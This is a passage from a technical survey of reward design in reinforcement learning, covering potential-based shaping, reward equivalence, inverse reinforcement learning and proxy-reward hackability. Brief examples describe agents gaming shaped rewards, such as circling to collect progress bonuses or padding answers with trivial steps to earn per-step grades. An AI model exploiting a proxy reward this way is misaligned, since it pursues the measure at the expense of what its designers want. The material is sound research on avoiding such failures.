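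Kazemi and colleagues solve this for absolute liveness goals, which a satisfying run still satisfies after any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. Both $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,g$ and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$ are absolute liveness goals. A reward machine for such a goal can safely restart its memory, because if the rest of the run satisfies the goal, so does the whole run. They construct reward machines that keep the product communicating, and prove that learning converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments on continuing tasks, the method reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating.

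The restriction excludes safety goals and the petrol-station goal because one early mistake can permanently violate either. In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness goal is always 0 or 1, so the method never has to trade off different chances of permanent failure. Kazemi and colleagues also extend the method to maximize an ordinary average reward among the policies that satisfy the goal. A patrol robot, for example, could save energy while still making its rounds.

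## Adding rewards without changing the optimal policy

Even a reward that matches the goal exactly can be hard to learn from if it arrives only at the end. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but this can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

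Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example of a bonus that changes the optimal policy. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each earlier move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1. There is no discounting, so the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before it reaches the goal.

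### The potential-shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to the form of the bonus and propose a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives each state a number, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each transition. Their theorem is that the policies that are optimal for $R+F$ are exactly those that are optimal for $R$, whatever the transition probabilities.

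To prove it, assume for now that $\gamma < 1$, that runs never end and that $\Phi$ is bounded. Over the first $T$ steps, the added rewards telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ tends to 0, so the return of every run changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Taking expectations,

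$$J_{R+F}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The policy has no influence on where the run starts, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

This proves more than the theorem requires, because shaping leaves the difference in value between any two policies unchanged. It therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies and the regret of each one. A policy within 0.01 of the best shaped return is also within 0.01 of the best original return, in every environment. The result also holds for policies with memory, because the cancellation happens within each run.

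The shaping rewards cancel in a loop between two states. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(s) = 0$ and $\Phi(s') = 1$. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and moving back earns $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. The second reward comes one step later, so the loop's discounted total is $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$. A naive progress bonus would give 0.9 for the move to $s'$ and nothing for the move back, so an agent that circles forever would collect $0.9\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) \approx 4.7$. Suppose the agent could also finish the task from $s'$ for a reward of 3. Going there and finishing at once would earn $0.9 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.6$, so it would prefer to circle.

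The proof in Klassen's slides works state by state. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from it gives a function that satisfies the optimality equation for the shaped reward, and therefore

$$Q_{R+F}(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one remains the best.

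### Choosing a potential

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but not how quickly a learner finds one. If $\Phi(s)$ equaled the best achievable return from $s$, the best shaped return would be 0 from every state, and the agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead. Designers don't know this ideal $\Phi$, but they can try to approximate it.

Ng and colleagues did so on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so from $d$ squares away it needs about $d/0.8$ steps. This suggests the potential $\Phi = -d/0.8$, which adds a bonus of 1.25 for each square closer to the goal. Away from the walls, the average bonus for heading toward the goal is $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, which cancels the step's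 reward of −1. Heading away from the goal gives an average total reward of −2 per step.

For learners that store estimates of $Q$, shaping amounts to a choice of starting point. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares one learner that receives shaping rewards with another that doesn't but starts with every estimate higher by $\Phi(s)$. Q-learning changes an estimate in proportion to an error term, and the two learners' errors are equal:

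$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

Given the same experience, the second learner's estimates therefore stay $\Phi(s)$ higher. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the estimates within a state, so the two learners also behave alike. If the estimates are stored in a table, the designer can initialize them to the potential instead of adding rewards.

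The equivalence also shows how a legitimate potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting with estimates that are too high keeps this time polynomial.

### Why no other bonus works everywhere

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks the potential form can make the agent choose a suboptimal policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) breaks the argument into two steps.

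First, suppose that all runs from a given state collect the same discounted total of $F$. Call minus that total $\Phi(s)$. A run that begins by moving from $s$ to $s'$ collects $F(s,a,s')$ and then $\gamma$ times the total from $s'$, so

$$-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\,\Phi(s'),$$

which is the potential form. If $F$ doesn't have this form, two runs from the same state must collect different totals, say 0 and 1. Now let the dynamics offer the agent a choice between these runs, and let the original reward make the first worth 0.5 more. The agent should choose the first, but adding $F$ makes the second worth 0.5 more.

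The original proof allows any transition between any two states, but a designer usually knows more about which transitions are possible. In a grid world, for instance, the designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues prove that bounded potentials remain the only safe choice under such partial knowledge, given one condition. For any two possible successors of a state, some environment consistent with the designer's knowledge must let the agent control which one it reaches by taking different actions.

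The converse also requires the same $F$ to work for every original reward. A designer who knows both the reward and the dynamics has other options, such as penalizing an action already known to be suboptimal. This penalty doesn't change the optimal policies, but no potential can produce it, because $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action. A designer who knows only the dynamics can also make further changes, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* classifies (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023).

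### Where the cancellation fails

Training usually runs in episodes that end at a goal or a time limit. If an episode ends after $N$ steps, shaping adds a total of $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the policy can influence the last state $s_N$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with reward 0 whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1.

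The agent keeps the gain from the final state's potential because the episode ends before later bonuses can cancel it. If the agent stayed in that state forever, it would receive $\gamma\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_N)$ at each step, for a discounted total of $-\Phi(s_N)$. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at whatever state ends the episode, so the last transition removes all the remaining potential. If a time limit ends one episode in some state, that state can keep its usual potential in other episodes. Dropping the bonus on the last transition doesn't help, because the states just before the end can have different potentials and cause the same error.

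A nonzero final potential doesn't change the optimal policy if it adds the same amount to every run. In Klassen's bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. Moving back now subtracts an extra 3 from the reward, so round trips no longer increase the total. With no discounting and only one goal, every run that finishes gains 9 from the potential.

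The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one in the return. Suppose a designer trains with $\gamma$ but computes the bonus with a different factor $\beta$. The added total is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\beta-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The last term is an ordinary reward of $(\beta-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. A natural mistake is to use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which sets $\beta = 1$, while training with $\gamma = 0.99$. The term then gives an agent that stays forever in a state with a potential of 50 a reward of 0.5 per step. The discounted total is 50, which may be more than the agent would get by finishing. For long-run average reward, the plain difference is correct, because it adds a total of $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ over $T$ steps, and this total divided by $T$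 goes to zero as $T$ grows.

Finally, the potential must be bounded. It always is with finitely many states, but Jenner and colleagues point out that it can be unbounded with infinitely many. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on the number line and walks either right or left forever, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Let the potential be $2^n$ at each position $n \geq 0$ and 0 at every negative position. Each step to the right earns a bonus of $0.5 \times 2^{n+1} - 2^n = 0$. The first step to the left earns $-1$, and later ones earn 0. The bonus therefore favors going right by 1 even though it has the potential form, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays at 1 on the way right instead of shrinking to 0.

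### Potentials that depend on time or action

The telescoping argument still holds if the potential changes during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the bonus $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$ also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The bonus adds the discounted value of $\Phi_{t+1}(s')$ when the agent enters $s'$ at time $t+1$ and subtracts $\Phi_{t+1}(s')$ when it leaves, even if the designer has revised the potential since, so the two terms cancel after discounting. Using the newest potential for both terms would break the cancellation.

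A potential may also depend on the action, which allows advice such as "turn left here". Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed this in 2003, with the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The total is now $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first choice. Suppose that two actions are worth 5 and 4 and have potentials of 3 and 0. Their shaped values are 2 and 4, so maximizing the shaped return picks the wrong action. To correct this, the agent must add the potential back before it chooses:

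$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\big[Q_{R+F}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big].$$

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined the two extensions so that a designer could offer any reward function as advice. Their method learns a potential that satisfies $\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$. Once learning converges, the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice on average. They argued that the agent only had to add back the potential's initial value, which they set to 0, so no correction was necessary.

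Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. For a choice at time $t$, the sum of later bonuses telescopes to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, so the agent must add back the current potential. Adding back the initial potential is correct only for the first choice. Without the correction, the agent maximizes the original reward plus the advice, as it would with the naive bonus.

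They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.3$, and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal that steps away and back forever collects 1 every two steps, or about 1.10 in total after discounting, which is more than the 1 for reaching the goal. The uncorrected method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected one did. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential kept falling during training, so the value the agent added back was lower than the one used earlier in the bonuses, and this discouraged the actions the advice favored.

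Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it to help choose actions, with a weight that falls to 0 during training. After that, the agent learns as it ordinarily would from the original reward, so it reaches the optimal policy if ordinary learning does. Good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task.

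### Shaping without a potential

Exploration bonuses are harder to add without changing the optimal policy, because they usually depend on everything the agent has seen. One common type, random network distillation, rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. An agent trained this way can neglect its task and seek out anything that stays unfamiliar, such as a television that shows random images.

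*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that adds such bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. This makes the total zero if no bonus depends on actions taken after it. But the subtraction must make up for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 given 1,000 steps before the end requires subtracting $0.99^{-1000}$, or about 23,000, at the last step. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes and rare rewards, agents trained with this method never scored. PIES did well at first, but its scores dropped as the weight on the bonus approached 0.

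Forbes and colleagues require only that the actions that are best under the original reward remain tied for best and that all others remain worse. The actions' values needn't shift equally. If the best action is worth 5 and another is worth 3, a bonus may raise the second to 4.5. If the bonus would raise it to 7, their method subtracts slightly more than 2. They prove that some bonuses of this kind can't be written as potentials. This is compatible with the converse, because the correction requires estimates of value under the original reward, and those values depend on the dynamics.

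The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and, roughly, that training doesn't settle on a policy that could be improved by changing one action in one state. The estimates are poor early in training, so one version of the method phases the corrections in gradually. The paper tests only one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Over 20 runs, the gradual version scored significantly higher than the exploration bonus alone. The other versions had higher average scores than the bonus alone.

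*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training, and examines when their guarantees still hold in modern systems. For instance, many learners store and reuse old transitions, and the stored bonuses may no longer cancel if they come from different versions of the potential. Rescaling rewards during training can also prevent cancellation, if the scale changes between a bonus and the later term meant to offset it. How fast a shaping reward can change without destabilizing the learner remains an open question.

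### Rewards for each token or step

Delayed feedback is also a problem for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of one), and a reward model typically scores only the finished answer. Rewards are usually undiscounted.

A potential $\Phi$ meets the theorem's conditions if it is any score computed from the text so far and is set to 0 once the answer is complete. Suppose the prompt scores 0.2, the partial answer scores 0.5 and then 0.4, and the finished answer earns a reward of 0.9. The shaped rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7, the final reward minus the prompt's score. Every answer to this prompt loses the same 0.2, so the best policy is unchanged even if $\Phi$ is a poor measure of partial text.

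Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the reward model's score for an answer among its tokens. They use the attention weights that the model already computes when scoring the answer, which indicate how much each token contributes to the calculation. Token $i$ gets the reward $\alpha_i r$, where $r$ is the final score and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. They present this as potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to $r$ times the sum of the weights so far.

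This $\Phi$ doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. It depends on the final score and weights, so the potential of the same partial text varies with how the answer continues. It also ends at $r$ instead of 0, so adding the token rewards to the original reward doubles the total to $2r$. This leaves the best answers unchanged but alters the balance between the reward and any penalty for departing from the reference model. In practice, Chan and colleagues use a weighted average of the two rewards, which keeps the total at $r$, so every complete answer keeps its original return for a simpler reason than the one in their proof.

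Equal totals are enough if the optimizer credits every token with the whole return. PPO, the algorithm in their experiments, credits a token mainly with the rewards that come after it. This is valid only if earlier rewards don't depend on later tokens, the same condition that the exploration method above required. The simplest scheme of this type, which spreads the score evenly over the answer, can make a longer, worse answer look better when judged by the rewards still to come. After 50 tokens, an answer that will stop at 60 tokens with a score of 8 has $8 \times 10/60 \approx 1.3$ still to come, while one that will run to 200 tokens with a score of 6 has $6 \times 150/200 = 4.5$.

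The experiments instead measure how well training raises the reward model's score. On generating positive film reviews, the attention method averaged 8.32 during training, against 7.21 with a single final reward and 6.60 with even spreading. On dialogue, it averaged 6.55, against 5.78 with a single final reward and 6.44 with even spreading, so even spreading accounts for most of the gain there. An automated judge preferred the attention method's dialogue answers to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues saw no extra overoptimization but warn that raising the proxy more effectively could make it worse.

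*SCAR* (2025) replaces attention with Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among contributors. Each piece of text receives the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which the pieces could be added. These shares sum to the score of the full text minus the score of no text, so the total is correct up to a constant. But a piece's share still depends on the pieces that follow it, so the shares don't come from a potential over the text so far either.

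*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) presents a method for reinforcement learning in general that doesn't even require the shaped rewards to add up to the original reward. The paper acknowledges that potential-based methods offer stronger guarantees.

Developers can also have people or models grade each step of an answer and add up the grades. If each step that looks correct earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong answer with 30 trivial but correct steps earns 3, while a right answer in five steps earns 1.5. Like the bicycle rider rewarded for progress, the model then has an incentive to collect intermediate rewards instead of reaching the goal. Developers can remove this incentive by grading the whole solution so far and rewarding each step only by the change in that grade, which serves as the potential and is set to 0 at the end.

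## When two reward functions are equivalent

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing the behavior it leads to. Other changes do this too, and which are safe depends on what the reward is for. If the optimizer always finds the exact optimum, the reward only has to have the right optimal policies. If training may stop early, the reward should also rank the other policies correctly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues represent each purpose by a function $f$ that maps a reward to what the designer needs from it, such as the set of optimal policies. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent for that purpose if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$.

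### Changes that preserve behavior

Besides potential shaping, a designer can multiply the reward by a positive constant, which rescales every policy's value. Another safe change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. If an action leads to two next states with equal probability, paying 0 for one and 2 for the other has the same expected value as paying 1 for both. Next-state redistribution is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state:

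$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,R_2(s,a,s').$$

It can also change the rewards for impossible transitions in any way.

Shaping, scaling and redistribution all preserve the order of all policies. If only the optimal policies matter, the designer has more freedom. Pick any function $\psi$ of the state, and choose the new reward $R_2$ so that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

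with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Then $\psi$ satisfies the optimality equation for $R_2$, so it is the best achievable return, and the same actions achieve it. The other actions can have any expected reward below the limit. For example, in an environment with one state and three actions, the rewards 3, 2, 0 and 3, 0, 2 have the same optimal policy but rank the other two actions in opposite orders.

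Some training methods add a bonus for randomness. An entropy-regularized policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t H_t\Big],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return, the entropy $H_t$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions at step $t$, and $\alpha > 0$ is a weight. Scaling the reward changes this policy. With one state and $\alpha = 1$, the policy chooses an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose reward is lower by 1. If all rewards double, the ratio rises to about 7.4. Shaping doesn't affect these ratios, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

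| What the two rewards share | Changes that preserve it | Class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving change | Dynamics and discount factor |
| Order of all policies | Shaping, redistribution, positive scaling | Dynamics and discount factor |
| Entropy-regularized policy | Shaping, redistribution | Dynamics and discount factor |
| Expected return of each action in each state, for a given policy | Redistribution | Dynamics |
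| Preferences between all probability distributions over runs from the same state | Shaping, positive scaling | Discount factor |

### Why linearity determines the class

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

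One direction is simple to prove. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's value, redistribution leaves the values unchanged, and scaling multiplies them by a positive number. The new values are therefore $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ with $a > 0$, so the policies keep the same order.

For the other direction, suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ order all policies alike. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the best and worst policies, and assume that their values differ. Any policy $\pi$ has the same value under $R_1$ as a weighted coin toss that picks $\pi_+$ with some probability $q$ and $\pi_-$ otherwise. The two must also tie under $R_2$. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the coin toss has the weighted average of the two values under both rewards:

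$$J_1(\pi) = q\,J_1(\pi_+) + (1-q)\,J_1(\pi_-), \qquad J_2(\pi) = q\,J_2(\pi_+) + (1-q)\,J_2(\pi_-).$$

Solving the first equation for $q$ and substituting it into the second gives $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ again. Scaling accounts for $a$, and shaping can produce any $b$.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a dimension count to identify the reward changes that leave every policy's value exactly the same. With two states and two actions there are eight transitions, so a reward is a list of eight numbers. The occupancy measures span only three dimensions, which leaves five dimensions of reward changes that have no effect on any policy's value. Redistribution accounts for four of them, one for each combination of state and action. Potentials that average 0 over the starting states account for the fifth. The same argument works for any finite environment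 in which the agent can reach every state, so every change that preserves all policies' values is a combination of these two kinds.

### When the dynamics change

Rewards of 0 and 2 for two possible next states are equivalent to a constant reward of 1 only while the states are equally likely. If the environment changes so that the second state has probability 0.9, the expected reward rises to 1.8 under the first version but stays at 1 under the constant version. Suppose the agent can instead take a sure reward of 1.5. In the original environment it does so under both versions, but in the new one it does so only under the constant version.

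A tiny change in the dynamics can change the expected reward a lot, because redistribution can use arbitrarily large numbers. Rewards of −99 and 101 average 1 when the two next states are equally likely. If the probability of the second state rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the average becomes 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ at all between the old and new environments, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new one. This is a concern for a robot that learns its reward in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong.

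*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a slippery grid, where a move to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for all three outcomes, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If the floor stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward but −1 under the second.

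Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because shaping terms computed for the old factor no longer cancel. The distortion grows with the size of the potential.

The last row of the table gives a class that doesn't depend on the dynamics. It requires two rewards to order all probability distributions over runs the same way, including distributions that no policy could produce in any environment. This is stricter than requiring them to order policies the same way under all dynamics. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a reward gives 1 or 0.5 for an action, depending on which of two states follows, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two values gives a second reward that shaping and scaling can't produce from the first. Yet the two rewards order policies the same way in every environment, because they either both rank policies by how often they take that action or both always give 0.

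### Rewards that carry over

Restricting the reward to states and actions rules out redistribution, but the reward can still absorb shaping that was computed under the old dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. From $S$, action $a$ leads to $A$ and action $b$ leads to $B$, and the agent then returns to $S$. The true reward is 1 for each visit to $A$ and −1 for each visit to $B$. A learned reward of 1 for action $a$ and −1 for action $b$ has the same optimal policy. But if a new environment swaps the two destinations, an agent trained on the learned reward keeps choosing $a$, which now leads to $B$.

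Fu and colleagues therefore study rewards that depend only on the current state. Their theorem assumes that:

- the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state;
- the learned reward produces the demonstrator's entropy-regularized policy in the training environment;
- the training environment links all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.

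They conclude that the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under all dynamics. The constant is harmless if episodes never end, but if the agent can end an episode, a constant added at each step can change whether ending it is worthwhile.

The proof starts from the fact that two such rewards can differ only by shaping:

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a] - \Phi(s).$$

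The left side doesn't depend on the action, so all actions in a state must lead to the same expected potential. If each action has only one possible outcome, all the states that can follow $s$ must have the same potential. The links extend this equality to every state, so $\Phi$ is constant and the rewards differ by a constant.

A chessboard shows why the links matter. Suppose the agent must move to a square of the other color at every step. No state can lead to both a black and a white square, so black squares aren't linked to white ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 on white squares and −1 on black ones doesn't affect behavior, because the additions cancel as the agent alternates. If a new environment lets the agent stand still, it can collect an extra 0.9 at every step by staying on a white square. Letting the agent stand still during training would link the two colors and rule out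 these additions.

If actions have random outcomes, the argument needs a further condition, because equal expected potentials don't imply equal potentials. In the extreme case, every action in every state leads to a uniformly random state. All states are then linked, but the choice of action doesn't matter, so every state-only reward fits the demonstrations. A sufficient condition is that only constant potentials have the same expected value under all actions.

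Fu and colleagues also state a converse that is too strong, namely that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true reward makes it depend on the next state but preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. The counterexample in their proof ties the shaping term to the action instead of the state the agent reaches.

Their learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. The classifier's score contains $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $h$ can absorb shaping so that $g$ doesn't have to. In one experiment, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130 on average over five runs. A policy that had imitated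 the original robot scored −59 when reused, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance. On a different running task with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward could also depend on actions.

### What demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, such as recordings of a person driving. It needs a model of how the demonstrator's behavior depends on the reward. Common models assume that the demonstrator is optimal, entropy-regularized, or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best achievable return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

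Even with unlimited data, many reward functions fit the same behavior. This ambiguity is harmless if they are all equivalent for the learner's purpose. If the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularized, the reward functions that fit its behavior differ only by shaping and redistribution. They all order policies correctly, so the learner can optimize any of them as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

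An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a Boltzmann-rational one. If a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta = 1$ takes three routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, the learner can infer that each route's value is about 1 below the previous one's. An optimal driver who always takes the first route reveals nothing about how the other two compare. If two routes are tied for best and the driver always takes the same one, the learner can't tell that the other is also optimal. Recordings of an optimal driver also leave out situations the driver avoids.

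Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. For instance, an action might have two possible outcomes with unknown rewards. If a learner knows that the action's expected reward is 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and 1.8 when the second has probability 0.9, it can work out that the first outcome's reward is 0 and the second's is 2.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

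Some errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator are harmless. If the demonstrator's true $\beta$ is 2 but the learner assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true reward, which doesn't change the order of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann model this is the only kind of error that always preserves the order. For the entropy-regularized model, the only such error is a wrong $\alpha$.

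A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can be wrong about the demonstrator in more ways if only the optimal policies matter. The demonstrator only has to take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. For example, suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 0, and the demonstrator chooses them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The learner wrongly concludes that the last two are equally good, but still identifies the best action.

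An entropy-regularized demonstrator can violate this condition. Suppose it chooses between two rooms, each with ten actions. In room A, one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give −100, while in room B all ten give 0.5. Room A has the higher best return, but with $\alpha = 1$ the demonstrator also gets a bonus of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for choosing at random in room B. It therefore goes to room B more often, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that room B has the higher best return.

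The optimality model tolerates no errors. For example, if the demonstrator takes a suboptimal action by mistake, the learner treats that action as optimal.

None of these models is robust to a mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1.8, and a safe action gives 2.5. A learner who thinks the risky action's two outcomes are equally likely may explain the demonstrator's choices by assigning 3.6 to the first outcome and 0 to the second. In the real environment, those rewards give the risky action an expected reward of 3.24, which is more than 2.5, so maximizing the learned reward leads to the wrong action.

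Skalse and Abate expected that a small mistake of this kind would usually lead to a reward with similar optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later proved that, in the worst case, even an arbitrarily small mistake can produce a learned reward that is almost unrelated to the true one. Mistakes about discounting are likely in practice because all three models assume a constant discount factor, whereas behavioral research suggests that people's discount rates change with the length of the delay.

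The same paper shows that small errors in the observed behavior can also be serious, even if the model is right. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ values one action 0.001 more than another. It chooses that action 50.025% of the time, and would choose it 49.975% of the time if its preference were reversed. Telling the two preferences apart reliably takes many millions of observations. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without affecting the demonstrator's choices.

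## How much an imperfect proxy can cost

Most proxies are not equivalent to the target, so designers need to know what they risk by optimizing one. The strictest test, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues call unhackability, requires that no change of policy within a given set raises the proxy and lowers the target.

The main illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because leaving out the kitchen can make a better plan tie with a worse one but never score below it.

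### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Consider an agent with one state and three actions. The target rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Over the three deterministic policies the pair is unhackable, because the proxy only ties the first two actions. With random policies it is hackable:

| Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward per step | Target reward per step |
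|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.54, 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.486 |

The policies form a triangle with the deterministic ones at its corners. Each reward is constant along straight contour lines across the triangle. The proxy's contours are parallel to the side that joins the first two actions, while the target's are slightly tilted. At any point inside the triangle, the two contours cross, and between them is a thin wedge of directions that increase the proxy reward but decrease the target reward. No move from one corner to another lies in this wedge, but some moves between stochastic policies do.

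The general theorem concerns any set of memoryless policies that contains an open set, which means roughly some policy together with all small variations of it. If two rewards are unhackable over such a set, then either they order its policies identically or one of them is constant on it. The geometry gives a short proof:

1. The occupancy measures of an open set of policies fill a small ball inside the polytope of all occupancy measures. Let $\eta$ be the center of the ball.
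2. Project each reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. Call the projections $v$ for the target and $\tilde v$ for the proxy. Moving from $\eta$ to $\eta + d$ changes the target value by $v\cdot d$ and the proxy value by $\tilde v\cdot d$. If either projection is zero, that reward is constant.
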